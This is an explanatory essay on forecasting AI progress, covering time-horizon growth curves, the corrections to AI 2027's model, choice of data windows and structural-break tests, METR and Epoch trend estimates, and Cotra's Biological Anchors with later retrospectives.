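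Random errors are a more serious problem for the second step. Suppose an AI system makes an average of ε fatal mistakes per hour of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length H is then e^(−εH), and its 80% time horizon is 0.22/ε. The time horizon is finite unless the error rate is zero. If the error rate halves every four months, the time horizon doubles every four months, so growth stays exponential. The system could still outperform people on tasks of every length, because people also fail more often on longer tasks.

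The AI Futures Project considers this possible but less likely than an unlimited time horizon. It imagines human programmers working 100 times faster, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has at least a 1.6% chance of success, the chance that one or more succeeds is at least 1 − 0.984^100, or 80%. This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently and that the programmers can recognise a success. It also assumes, without showing it, that each attempt's chance of success stays at or above 1.6% however long the task becomes.

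The group also argues that short and long tasks require different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mainly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly require planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills are similar across many long tasks, so the group expects progress on one task to carry over to others and later doublings to become easier. Titotal doubts this for current language models, which learn from enormous numbers of examples, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for year-long projects.

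Even if the time horizon eventually becomes unlimited, a forecaster cannot tell from the argument when growth will speed up. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes unlimited, although it expects a more gradual acceleration. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, thinks substantial acceleration will begin at time horizons of weeks to months. METR's current tasks are too short to test that view.

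### AI 2027's curve and its corrections

*AI 2027* included a time-horizon model that gave 45% weight to superexponential growth. In that case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

T + dT + d²T + … = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and infinitely many doublings take T/(1 − d) months. *AI 2027* used a d of 0.9 and a central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, so the curve reached infinity after 45 months. The curve belongs to the same family as von Foerster's hyperbola, but its exponent k is −ln 2/ln d, or 6.6, instead of about 1, so it accelerates more gently at first. These figures leave out the model's further speed-up from AI's help with research.

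The starting time horizon does not appear in T/(1 − d), so, as Titotal pointed out, the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if AI systems could currently handle only nanosecond-long tasks. The AI Futures Project replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems are, not on the date. This makes the assumption more coherent, but the forecaster then has to know how doubling times vary with capability, and the data provide little evidence of that.

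Titotal also compared two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, that fit METR's past measurements almost equally well. One had the *AI 2027* form, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and its time horizon became infinite before 2030. The other gave a time horizon of only a few months in 2030. When titotal compared six curves, the forecast dates for a superhuman programmer ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agreed that many different curves fit the past data.

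Titotal found a clearer fault by running the model backwards. *AI 2027* assumed that AI was already speeding up research by about 10%, and that this effect would grow. Extended into the past, the formula implied that AI had once slowed research down, and the superexponential curve fit the earlier time horizons badly. The AI Futures Project traced this to a programming error. Correcting it greatly improved the curve's fit to the past data. The group attributes the improved fit partly to luck, because it had not checked the curve against that data before publication.

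That correction alone moved the median date for a superhuman programmer back by nine months. With Lifland's estimates, all the corrections and improvements together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The curve's bad match with the past was strong evidence of a mistake, although a good match would have been only weak evidence for the curve.

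The group concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more than 45% weight, mainly because of its arguments about unlimited time horizons and long-task skills. Its later model keeps the same form and calls d the doubling difficulty growth factor. The difficulty of a doubling is the increase in the logarithm of effective compute needed to achieve it. If effective compute rises by a constant multiple in each period, a d of 1 gives exponential growth. A d above 1 makes each doubling harder than the last.

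The group's median estimate for d is 0.92. The group rejected values such as 0.7 partly because they matched the past poorly, but otherwise relied heavily on Lifland's sense of how difficult different doublings would be. His answers suggested that the curve accelerates too much at short time horizons relative to long ones. The group tried other formulas but found none about as simple that fitted his judgement better.

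With the model's default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the date of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from July 2034 to after 2045. Under a faster set of assumptions, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. In his note for METR, Kwa calls the argument for unlimited time horizons a good one but says there is little data on how quickly growth will accelerate. He notes that this parameter alone can move the model's date for an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

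### How much a fit can decide

The difference between a d of 0.92 and a d of 1 takes a long time to appear in measurements. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes four months. After 20 months, the time horizon has doubled 5 times if d is 1 and 6.1 times if d is 0.92. The two horizons then differ by a factor of 2.2, which is about the size of the error in a single METR estimate. After 32 months, the horizon has doubled 8 or 12.3 times, and the two differ by a factor of 19. Several accurate measurements could separate the curves earlier, but only if METR had enough long tasks to make them.

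Comparing fits also requires fitting each curve on the same scale. In 2025 a post on the discussion site LessWrong claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's time horizons better than an exponential, with about a third of the mean squared error. Its author had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and compared the errors on the original scale. When a reader fitted both on the original scale, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for a hyperbola with an exponent of 2. The author added a correction. The hyperbolas with exponents of 1 and 2 predicted infinite time horizons in November 2025 and May 2026 respectively, and both dates passed without AI systems that could complete arbitrarily long tasks.

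A fair comparison can eliminate curves that fit the existing data poorly. METR could reject a straight line on an ordinary scale, and Moss found no support for a power law that slows down. The forecaster then has to assign probabilities to the remaining curves, based on knowledge of what drives the trend, and use them to weight the dates the curves predict. Using only the curve with the best score would leave out most of the uncertainty.

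For distant thresholds, the probability a forecaster gives each curve shape can matter more than any estimated growth rate. A central 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability beyond its upper end. In Moss's analysis, the S-curve almost never reaches a time horizon of 125 years, so if the forecaster gives that shape more than about a 2.5% chance, the interval has no finite upper end.

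## Choosing the time window

After choosing a curve, a forecaster has to decide how far back the data should go. A long window gives a more precise growth rate, but if the rate changed during that period, the fit mixes the current rate with one that no longer applies. A short window leaves out most of the outdated data but estimates the growth rate from only a few points.

### Precision against bias

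Under the fixed-line model, the standard error of a fitted slope is

s / √(sum of squared distances of the data points from the middle of the window)

where s is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. For n evenly spaced points over L years, the sum is about nL²/12. Halving the window halves both n and L, so the sum falls to an eighth and the standard error rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Under a random walk with drift, the standard error is K/√m for m yearly steps, and halving the window raises it by √2, or about 1.4. More frequent measurements make the fixed-line estimate more precise, but they don't help with a random walk, where only the first and last values affect the slope.

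Shorter time windows give less precise estimates of growth in training compute. Sevilla and colleagues put the doubling time from 2010 to 2022 at between 5.0 and 6.2 months. For 2010 to 2016 alone, the interval is 3.9 to 8.5 months, and for 2016 to 2022 it is 4.9 to 10.0. Measured in doublings per year, these intervals are 3.6 and 2.7 times as wide as the one for the full period. The earlier half has the wider interval on this measure because it contains only 20 models, compared with 79 in the later half.

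To see the bias from a long window, suppose the growth rate of a random walk changed by d at some date, and the window contains *a* yearly steps from before the change and *b* from after it. The forecaster's estimate is the average of all the steps, so on average it misses the current rate by ad/(a + b). Adding the square of this bias to the variance gives the mean squared error of the estimated rate:

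[ad/(a + b)]² + K²/(a + b)

Using only the data from after the break gives K²/b. The older steps therefore improve the estimate only if

|d| < K√(1/a + 1/b)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the growth rates estimated separately before and after the break. Including the old data improves the forecast if the true change in growth rate is smaller than one standard error, but a conventional test detects a change only when the estimated difference is at least about two standard errors. A forecaster who pools the data whenever a test finds no break will therefore sometimes include old data that make the forecast worse.

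Using some of the data from before a break in the trend can be better than using all or none of it. If the growth rate changed by K and there have been two steps since the break, the mean squared error is 0.5K² with no older data, 0.44K² with one older step and 0.61K² with four.

### Tests for a structural break

The standard test for a break on a known date, which Chow published in 1960, compares two fits. The forecaster fits one line to the whole record, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the forecaster calculates whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

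F = [(R₁ − R₂)/2] / [R₂/(n − 4)]

R₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, R₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, and n is the number of data points. The 2 is the number of extra constants in the two-line fit, and the 4 is its total number of constants. If there is no break, F exceeds its critical value 5% of the time.

That 5% applies only to a date chosen in advance. If a forecaster runs independent tests at twenty dates, the chance of at least one false break is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Andrews therefore developed tests in 1993 that set a higher critical value for the largest F among all candidate dates, and Bai and Perron later extended the approach to several breaks. A forecaster who picks a date from a graph has in effect compared all the dates by eye, so that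 date needs the same stricter test, even if the forecaster later names an event near the bend.

Basic versions of these tests also assume that deviations from the line are independent. A random walk with a constant average growth rate often looks like two lines, so the basic tests find too many breaks in it.

### Forecasting after a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out when a forecaster should keep data from before a break. Older data are most useful if the break was small and recent and the data became noisier afterwards. If the break was large, or the old data are much noisier than the new, the forecaster should use only the later data.

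Pesaran and Timmermann then compared several methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. Using the full record gave the best forecasts when there was no break, and generally also did so when only the amount of noise changed. When the relationship between the variables changed, the best method depended on the size and date of the break. For a small break at observation 25 of 100, the estimated break date averaged observation 16. For large breaks at observation 75, it averaged 62, so the window meant to cover only the period after the break contained almost 40 observations instead of 25. This error did little harm because, with so few observations since the break, including some older ones still improves the forecast.

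One of the methods used the estimated date and size of the break to calculate how much data from before the break to keep. It generally did slightly worse than discarding all data before the estimated date, because both estimates were too inaccurate. Cross-validation and pooling, which need no break date, often did well. Cross-validation chooses the window whose forecasts were most accurate over the last quarter of the record, and pooling averages the forecasts from all windows. When there was no break, these two methods raised the squared error by only two or three percent.

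AI forecasters have much shorter records. In these simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann required at least ten observations between breaks, and METR's January 2026 trend has only 11 state-of-the-art models. The simulations also tested forecasts only one step ahead. In the random-walk formula, a longer lead time multiplies the slope's bias and standard error by the same factor, so it doesn't change the best window as long as no further break occurs.

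### Three eras of training compute

The clearest break in AI data came around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 (interval 17.0 to 29.3), then every 5.7 months among regular models (interval 4.3 to 9.0). The two intervals are far apart, and starting the later period in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time by only about 0.1 months, so the exact date of the break matters little.

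Their third era, which begins with the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, is much less certain. The large-scale models started two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower growth might be noise and were not confident that these models formed a separate trend. Fitting them together with regular models over a short window can give very different doubling times, from OpenAI's 3.4 months to more than two years in Lyzhov's comparison.

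A forecast of training compute made at the start of 2012 would have been far too low because the trend broke around 2010. Data from 1952 to 2011 give a doubling time of 19.6 months, which implies about 70-fold growth over the next ten years. Training compute actually doubled every 5.7 months and grew about two million-fold. A shorter window would have helped little, because only seven of the 26 models dated from 2010 or 2011.

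### METR's doubling times from three starting years

The starting year of the fit changes the growth rate of AI time horizons by more than a factor of two. The table gives METR's doubling times under its old set of tasks and the larger set it adopted in January 2026, with intervals in brackets where METR published them. The last column applies the new doubling times to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, or one working month, from there takes 4.97 doublings.

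| Window starts | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

The dates span about 17 months. The interval for the window from 2023 runs from May 2027 to February 2028, which excludes the central dates from both other windows. Reporting only that interval would leave out most of the disagreement between the windows.

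The new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth for the two shorter windows and hardly changed it for the longest. The result for the longest window was stable partly because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so their old estimates still determine the early part of the line.

The window from 2024 also begins after a slow year. In the new estimates, GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November version. If growth follows a fixed trend line and 2023 was a temporary dip below it, a fit that starts from the dip includes the recovery and overestimates the trend's growth rate. If growth is a random walk, the shortfall was permanent and starting there causes no bias.

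Measurement noise is another reason for caution with short windows. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although they were released 15 months apart and the newer model was clearly better. The post argues that METR's chart can show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. A METR employee replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant even when their intervals overlap.

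The first evidence from after the January fit favours the shortest window. Globaia, in an explainer on AI trends, gives METR's time horizon for April 2026 as roughly 17 hours. An extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 17 hours in April 2026 using the doubling time since 2024, in July using the one since 2023, and in October using the one since 2019. However, this is a single result, and it is above the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

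### The acceleration of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to have sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of about 85% in the rate (nearer 90% in Epoch's first calculation).

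Epoch AI compared this bent line with a single straight line using AIC and BIC, two scores that fall as the fit gets closer and rise with each extra constant. Lower is better, and the bent line scored 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. These scores imply that the bend removed about 40% of the squared error, giving an F statistic of about 10. If the date of the bend had been chosen in advance, an F of 4.6 would have been significant at the 5% level. If the search through 5,000 overlapping dates was equivalent to about seven independent tests, it would find a break this strong by chance around 5% of the time.

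This calculation assumes independent deviations, and the evidence for a break is weaker if shocks accumulate. In the four years from March 2022 to March 2026, the record rose by about 7 points, less than 1 point, 16 points and 16 points. Two slow years followed by two fast ones fit a break in early 2024, but a random walk with constant drift would also put the two largest steps last one time in six, because every order of the four steps is equally likely.

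The size of the acceleration also depends on the window before the break. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 104 to 119 between December 2021 and March 2022, and by less than 9 points in the two years to April 2024. Without that early jump, the old rate would have been about 4 points a year and the acceleration much larger. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x for the acceleration.

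Reasoning models could have caused the bend, even though OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The 90% interval for the bend's date ends just before that, running from March 2023 to August 2024, but the fitted line could bend and not jump, so a sudden gain from these models would have pulled the bend towards an earlier date. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, also warn that looking for a single break is a simplification, because real accelerations may be more gradual.

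Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one observation to the window and repeated the process. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

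A single line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. That benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. It also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

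Later results are close to the faster trend. Extrapolating from Gemini 3 Pro, the last record in the original analysis, gives a score of about 161.7 for June 2026 at 15.5 points a year and 157.7 at 8.3 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier non-reasoning ones. Another 20-point gain, equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take 17 months at 14 points a year and 29 months at 8.3.

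A change in slope is meaningful only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a critique of such measures, compares the ECI to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. If high scores are easier to raise than low ones, steady progress would look like acceleration. METR's time horizons have a more concrete unit, and Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration there too, in October 2024. The ECI's acceleration is therefore less likely to be purely an artefact of its scale, although the two measures cover similar kinds of work.

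### A price trend with few steps

When a series moves in steps, a short window can reverse the sign of a trend. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated the price of using AI models of a given capability from 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). In the last seven of those months, it rose by 0.05 in logarithms.

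The interval for the seven months runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so it excludes the fall of 0.30 that the longer trend implies. Prices may really have stopped falling, but the earlier decline was uneven too. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and the largest movements came when companies released cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. A window shows a steep fall if it contains one of these releases and may show none if it lies between them, so the number of new releases in the window is more informative than the thousands of prices.

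Zhu's results also bear on the question of units, because two capability scales can agree on which model is better and still give very different growth rates. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it reduced the yearly fall by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of the three treatments of measurement error.

### Recent data against the long record

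Recent data are the better guide if the causes of growth have changed and the new ones will last. For example, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of AI companies looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, although it grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. If the two had equal revenue and grew 3.5x and 10x, the total would grow 6.75x, and its growth would keep rising as Anthropic's share increased, even though neither company had accelerated. A long window underestimates such a trend while both companies keep up their pace. Forecasting each company separately avoids the choice of window, but the forecaster must then judge whether Anthropic can sustain 10x growth at a much larger size.

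The long record is the better guide if the recent speed-up is temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst suggests that AI developers are rapidly expanding new methods that started from very low spending and are much more expensive to scale. Growth would slow once spending on these methods caught up with the rest of the budget. Growth in the training compute of language models similarly slowed once their compute caught up with that of the largest systems. Popst also notes that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, which counts against the explanation that AI sped up its own development.

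How much weight to give recent data over the long record also depends on the lead time. Suppose the current growth rate has a constant chance of ending and lasts another four years on average, after which growth returns to its long-run rate. The recent rate should then get 88% of the weight in a one-year forecast, 57% in a five-year forecast and 37% in a ten-year forecast.

This mixture moves the forecast date for a one-month time horizon only from February to March 2027 if the two rates are METR's doubling times since 2024 and since 2019. Over ten years, the recent rate gives 41 doublings, the long-run rate gives 19 and the mixture gives 27. The four-year duration is an assumption, because seventy years of training-compute data contain one clear break and perhaps a second, too few to estimate how long a growth rate usually lasts.

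## From growth rates to a date

A forecaster turns a growth rate into a date by choosing a threshold. In AI forecasts, the threshold is often an amount of effective compute, and the date is the year when the largest training run should reach it.

### The date formula

Suppose the largest training run today has an effective compute of E₀ and the event in question requires E₁. Training compute grows by a constant multiple C each year, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a constant multiple A. After t years, effective compute is

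E₀ × (C × A)^t

The event becomes possible when this equals E₁. Taking logarithms to base 10 and solving for t gives the wait:

t = D / (c + a)

D is log₁₀(E₁/E₀), the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude. The growth rates c = log₁₀ C and a = log₁₀ A are the orders of magnitude that compute and algorithms add each year.

The table applies the formula to a distance of 12 orders of magnitude, with training compute growing 4.5x a year. The rates of algorithmic progress range from zero to the highest estimate based on catch-up costs.

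| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Wait for 12 orders of magnitude | Extra wait if the threshold is one order of magnitude higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (none) | 4.5x | 18.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 3x | 13.5x | 10.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 6x | 27x | 8.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 16x | 72x | 6.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 60x | 270x | 4.9 years | 0.4 years |

The rates differ 60-fold, but the waits differ less than fourfold because the formula uses logarithms. Most of the difference in waits arises at the slow end. Going from no algorithmic progress to 3x a year shortens the wait by nearly eight years, while going from 16x to 60x shortens it by about 18 months.

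### How errors reach the date

A given error in the threshold shifts the date by the same number of years whether the original forecast was for 5 years or 50. If the true threshold is one order of magnitude higher than assumed, the wait grows by 1/(c + a) years. An error in today's level of effective compute has the same effect.

An error in a growth rate changes the wait by a fixed proportion, so it shifts the date more in a long forecast than in a short one. If c + a is 20% lower than assumed, the wait is 25% longer, which adds 15 months to a five-year forecast and 12.5 years to a fifty-year one.

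Equal errors in the rate also have unequal effects on the date, because the rate is in the denominator. If algorithmic progress is estimated at 3x a year and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, the true value lies between 1.2x and 7.5x, a range that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The wait for 12 orders of magnitude then ranges from 7.9 years (2.8 below the central value) to 16.4 years (5.8 above it).

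The median date does not change, because half of the possible rates still lie on each side of the central one. The average date moves later, and the distribution gains a long tail of late dates. If growth rates close to zero have any real probability, the chance of waiting longer than a given time falls so slowly that, for very long waits, doubling the time only halves it.

Yearly shocks add further error to the forecast date. Projecting a level one order of magnitude too high shifts the date as much as setting the threshold one order too low, so dividing a projection's error by the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year roughly converts it into years. With six yearly steps of data and a ten-year lead time, the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of 5.2K. If K is 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two), the standard deviation is 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 1.4 years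 when effective compute grows 13.5x a year.

Forecasters sometimes hope that errors in several inputs will cancel. The variance of the combined growth rate is

σ_c² + σ_a² + 2ρσ_cσ_a

where σ_c and σ_a are the standard deviations of the two rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both standard deviations are 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the combined one is 0.28 for independent errors and 0.4 for perfectly correlated ones. Positive correlation is plausible, because a boom in AI investment pays for chips and also for researchers and experiments. A forecaster who fails to foresee the boom will underestimate both rates.

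Algorithmic progress is usually estimated as a residual, so researchers who overestimate the growth of compute underestimate algorithmic progress by the same amount, and the errors cancel in the sum, the growth of effective compute. An error in how strongly compute affects performance does change the sum. The forecast date still stays the same if the threshold is a benchmark score, because the error changes the distance to that score, measured in effective compute, by the same proportion. But the date does change if the threshold comes from outside the AI data, for example from an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, because nothing then offsets the error.

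### Biological Anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind bases its threshold on biology. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She used six hypotheses about how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, each with its own probability distribution.

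| Hypothesis | What sets the compute requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A roughly brain-sized model that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The brain-sized model, learning from hours or days at a time | 30% |
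| Long-horizon network | The brain-sized model, learning from months or years at a time | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in the brains of all our animal ancestors | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

For the three network hypotheses, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. She centred it on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience that make up one useful data point. It is a property of the training problem, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do. N is the number of data points, which rises with roughly the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. She used speaking speeds, reaction times and the firing rate of synapses to estimate that such a model would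 use each parameter between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. This gave her about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and raising H from a second to a year multiplies the compute required by 32 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. So her median estimate of the compute required ranged from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

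Cotra then set the probability that transformative AI needs less than 10^23 FLOP to zero, and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

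She gave only a 10% probability to computing requirements above those of the evolution hypothesis, which were already almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond anything affordable. She could see how someone might give 25%, but not 50%. She estimated that our ancestors' brains together performed about 3 × 10^24 operations a second. AlphaStar's entire training run therefore used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

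Cotra gave much less attention to the growth rates, which Hadshar (2023) sets out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and spending to then double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. Together these rates imply that effective compute grows 2.1x to 2.5x a year after 2025. At that pace, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes 31 to 37 years.

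Cotra wrote of the algorithmic input that she had “done very little research into algorithmic progress trends”. Her main source was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image recognition. She also cited a 13-month halving time for software that solves certain optimisation problems, and a colleague's reading of a 2013 study of six fields, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than most of this evidence indicated, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. She also reasoned that a transformative system might need advances on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She noted that some readers would prefer to adjust towards a faster rate.

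Hadshar points out that Cotra used a different halving time for each hypothesis. Cotra thought that if a small amount of compute was already nearly enough, better algorithms would have less waste to remove. She therefore paired low compute thresholds with slow algorithmic progress, which narrowed the range of dates a little.

In Epoch AI's comparison of timeline models, Cotra's model gives an 8% chance of sufficient compute by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. It can't reach 90% this century, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100 if all six hypotheses were too low. Her overall view at the time was close to the model's, with a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of roughly 2050, as she recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022).

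By August 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Some of her corrections show how errors in the same direction multiply. According to Hadshar, the 2020 forecast had used a chip whose successor was two to three times as powerful, and rental prices two to three times what large companies paid. It had also assumed that training runs achieve a third of a chip's peak speed, when the figure had risen to about half. Each error was threefold at most, but together they made computation look 6 to 14 times too expensive.

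### The 2026 retrospective

In 2026 Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened since. He found that she was about right on spending and the price of computation. But she had not accounted for training runs getting longer, and her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low, at 1.3x a year instead of 3.0x. By his figures, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x.

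Alexander describes the distance from 2020's largest models to the threshold as 12 orders of magnitude. At 3.6x a year that takes 21.6 years, and at 10.7x it takes 11.7, so the expected date moves from about 2042 to 2032. Correcting the algorithmic rate alone raises growth to 8.3x and shortens the wait to 13.1 years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77% of the gap between expected and observed growth. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because her inputs imply slower growth after 2025.)

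The error in Cotra's algorithmic rate has two parts. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, algorithms would have improved 1.7x a year and the wait would have been 18 years. Her downward adjustment therefore added about three and a half years to the wait, and relying on the image-recognition result added another five. Astral Codex Ten attributes the second part to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target.

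The observed rate is uncertain, and 3.0x is near the bottom of the range of published estimates. With Ho's best guess of 10x and Alexander's figure of 3.6x a year for compute growth, effective compute grows 36x a year and the wait is 7.7 years. Cotra's rate looks too low on all of these estimates, but how far off it is depends on which one is right.

Alexander also overstates his case when he argues that the choice among Cotra's hypotheses hardly matters over 12 orders of magnitude. The medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 12.6 years to cover at 3.6x a year and 6.8 years at 10.7x. The 12.6-year difference is larger than the effect of correcting the algorithmic rate. His claim that the extremes offset each other is better supported. Keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the model's result, because that hypothesis lies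 near the middle of the mixture.

In a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, pointed out a problem with the threshold itself. Cotra had judged the efficiency of AI algorithms relative to the brain by comparing other artificial devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

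If so, the threshold has no clear base year from which to count algorithmic progress. A twenty-year error in the base year amounts to 2.3 orders of magnitude if algorithms improve 1.3x a year, but 9.5 if they improve 3.0x a year. Because the error grows with the rate of progress, it would be unwise to give much weight to how well the corrected model matches current expectations.

Two of the early critics whom Astral Codex Ten revisits made useful points. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought the model was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That objection has mattered little so far, but he also said that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the biological comparisons and expected researchers to find a new approach if existing methods were going to take until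 the 2050s. His argument implies that the date formula estimates the wait for only one route. If the known route has a 47% chance of success by 2050 and an independent new one has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Alexander doesn't think a new approach of this kind has appeared, and attributes the faster pace to existing methods.

### The superforecasters' inputs

Other forecasters made the opposite error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions). Three of the questions corresponded roughly to Cotra's growth inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and kept her distribution of thresholds.

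| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of sufficient compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date, using these inputs | about 2050 | about 2090 |

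The low starting cost shifts the date by a fixed amount, while the slower growth rates lengthen the whole wait. Over the 25 years from 2025, Cotra's rates for spending and price increase training compute by a factor of about a million, ignoring her cap on spending. The superforecasters' rates increase it by a factor of about 540. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this offset only part of the difference. Hadshar identifies the growth of spending as the largest cause of the later date.

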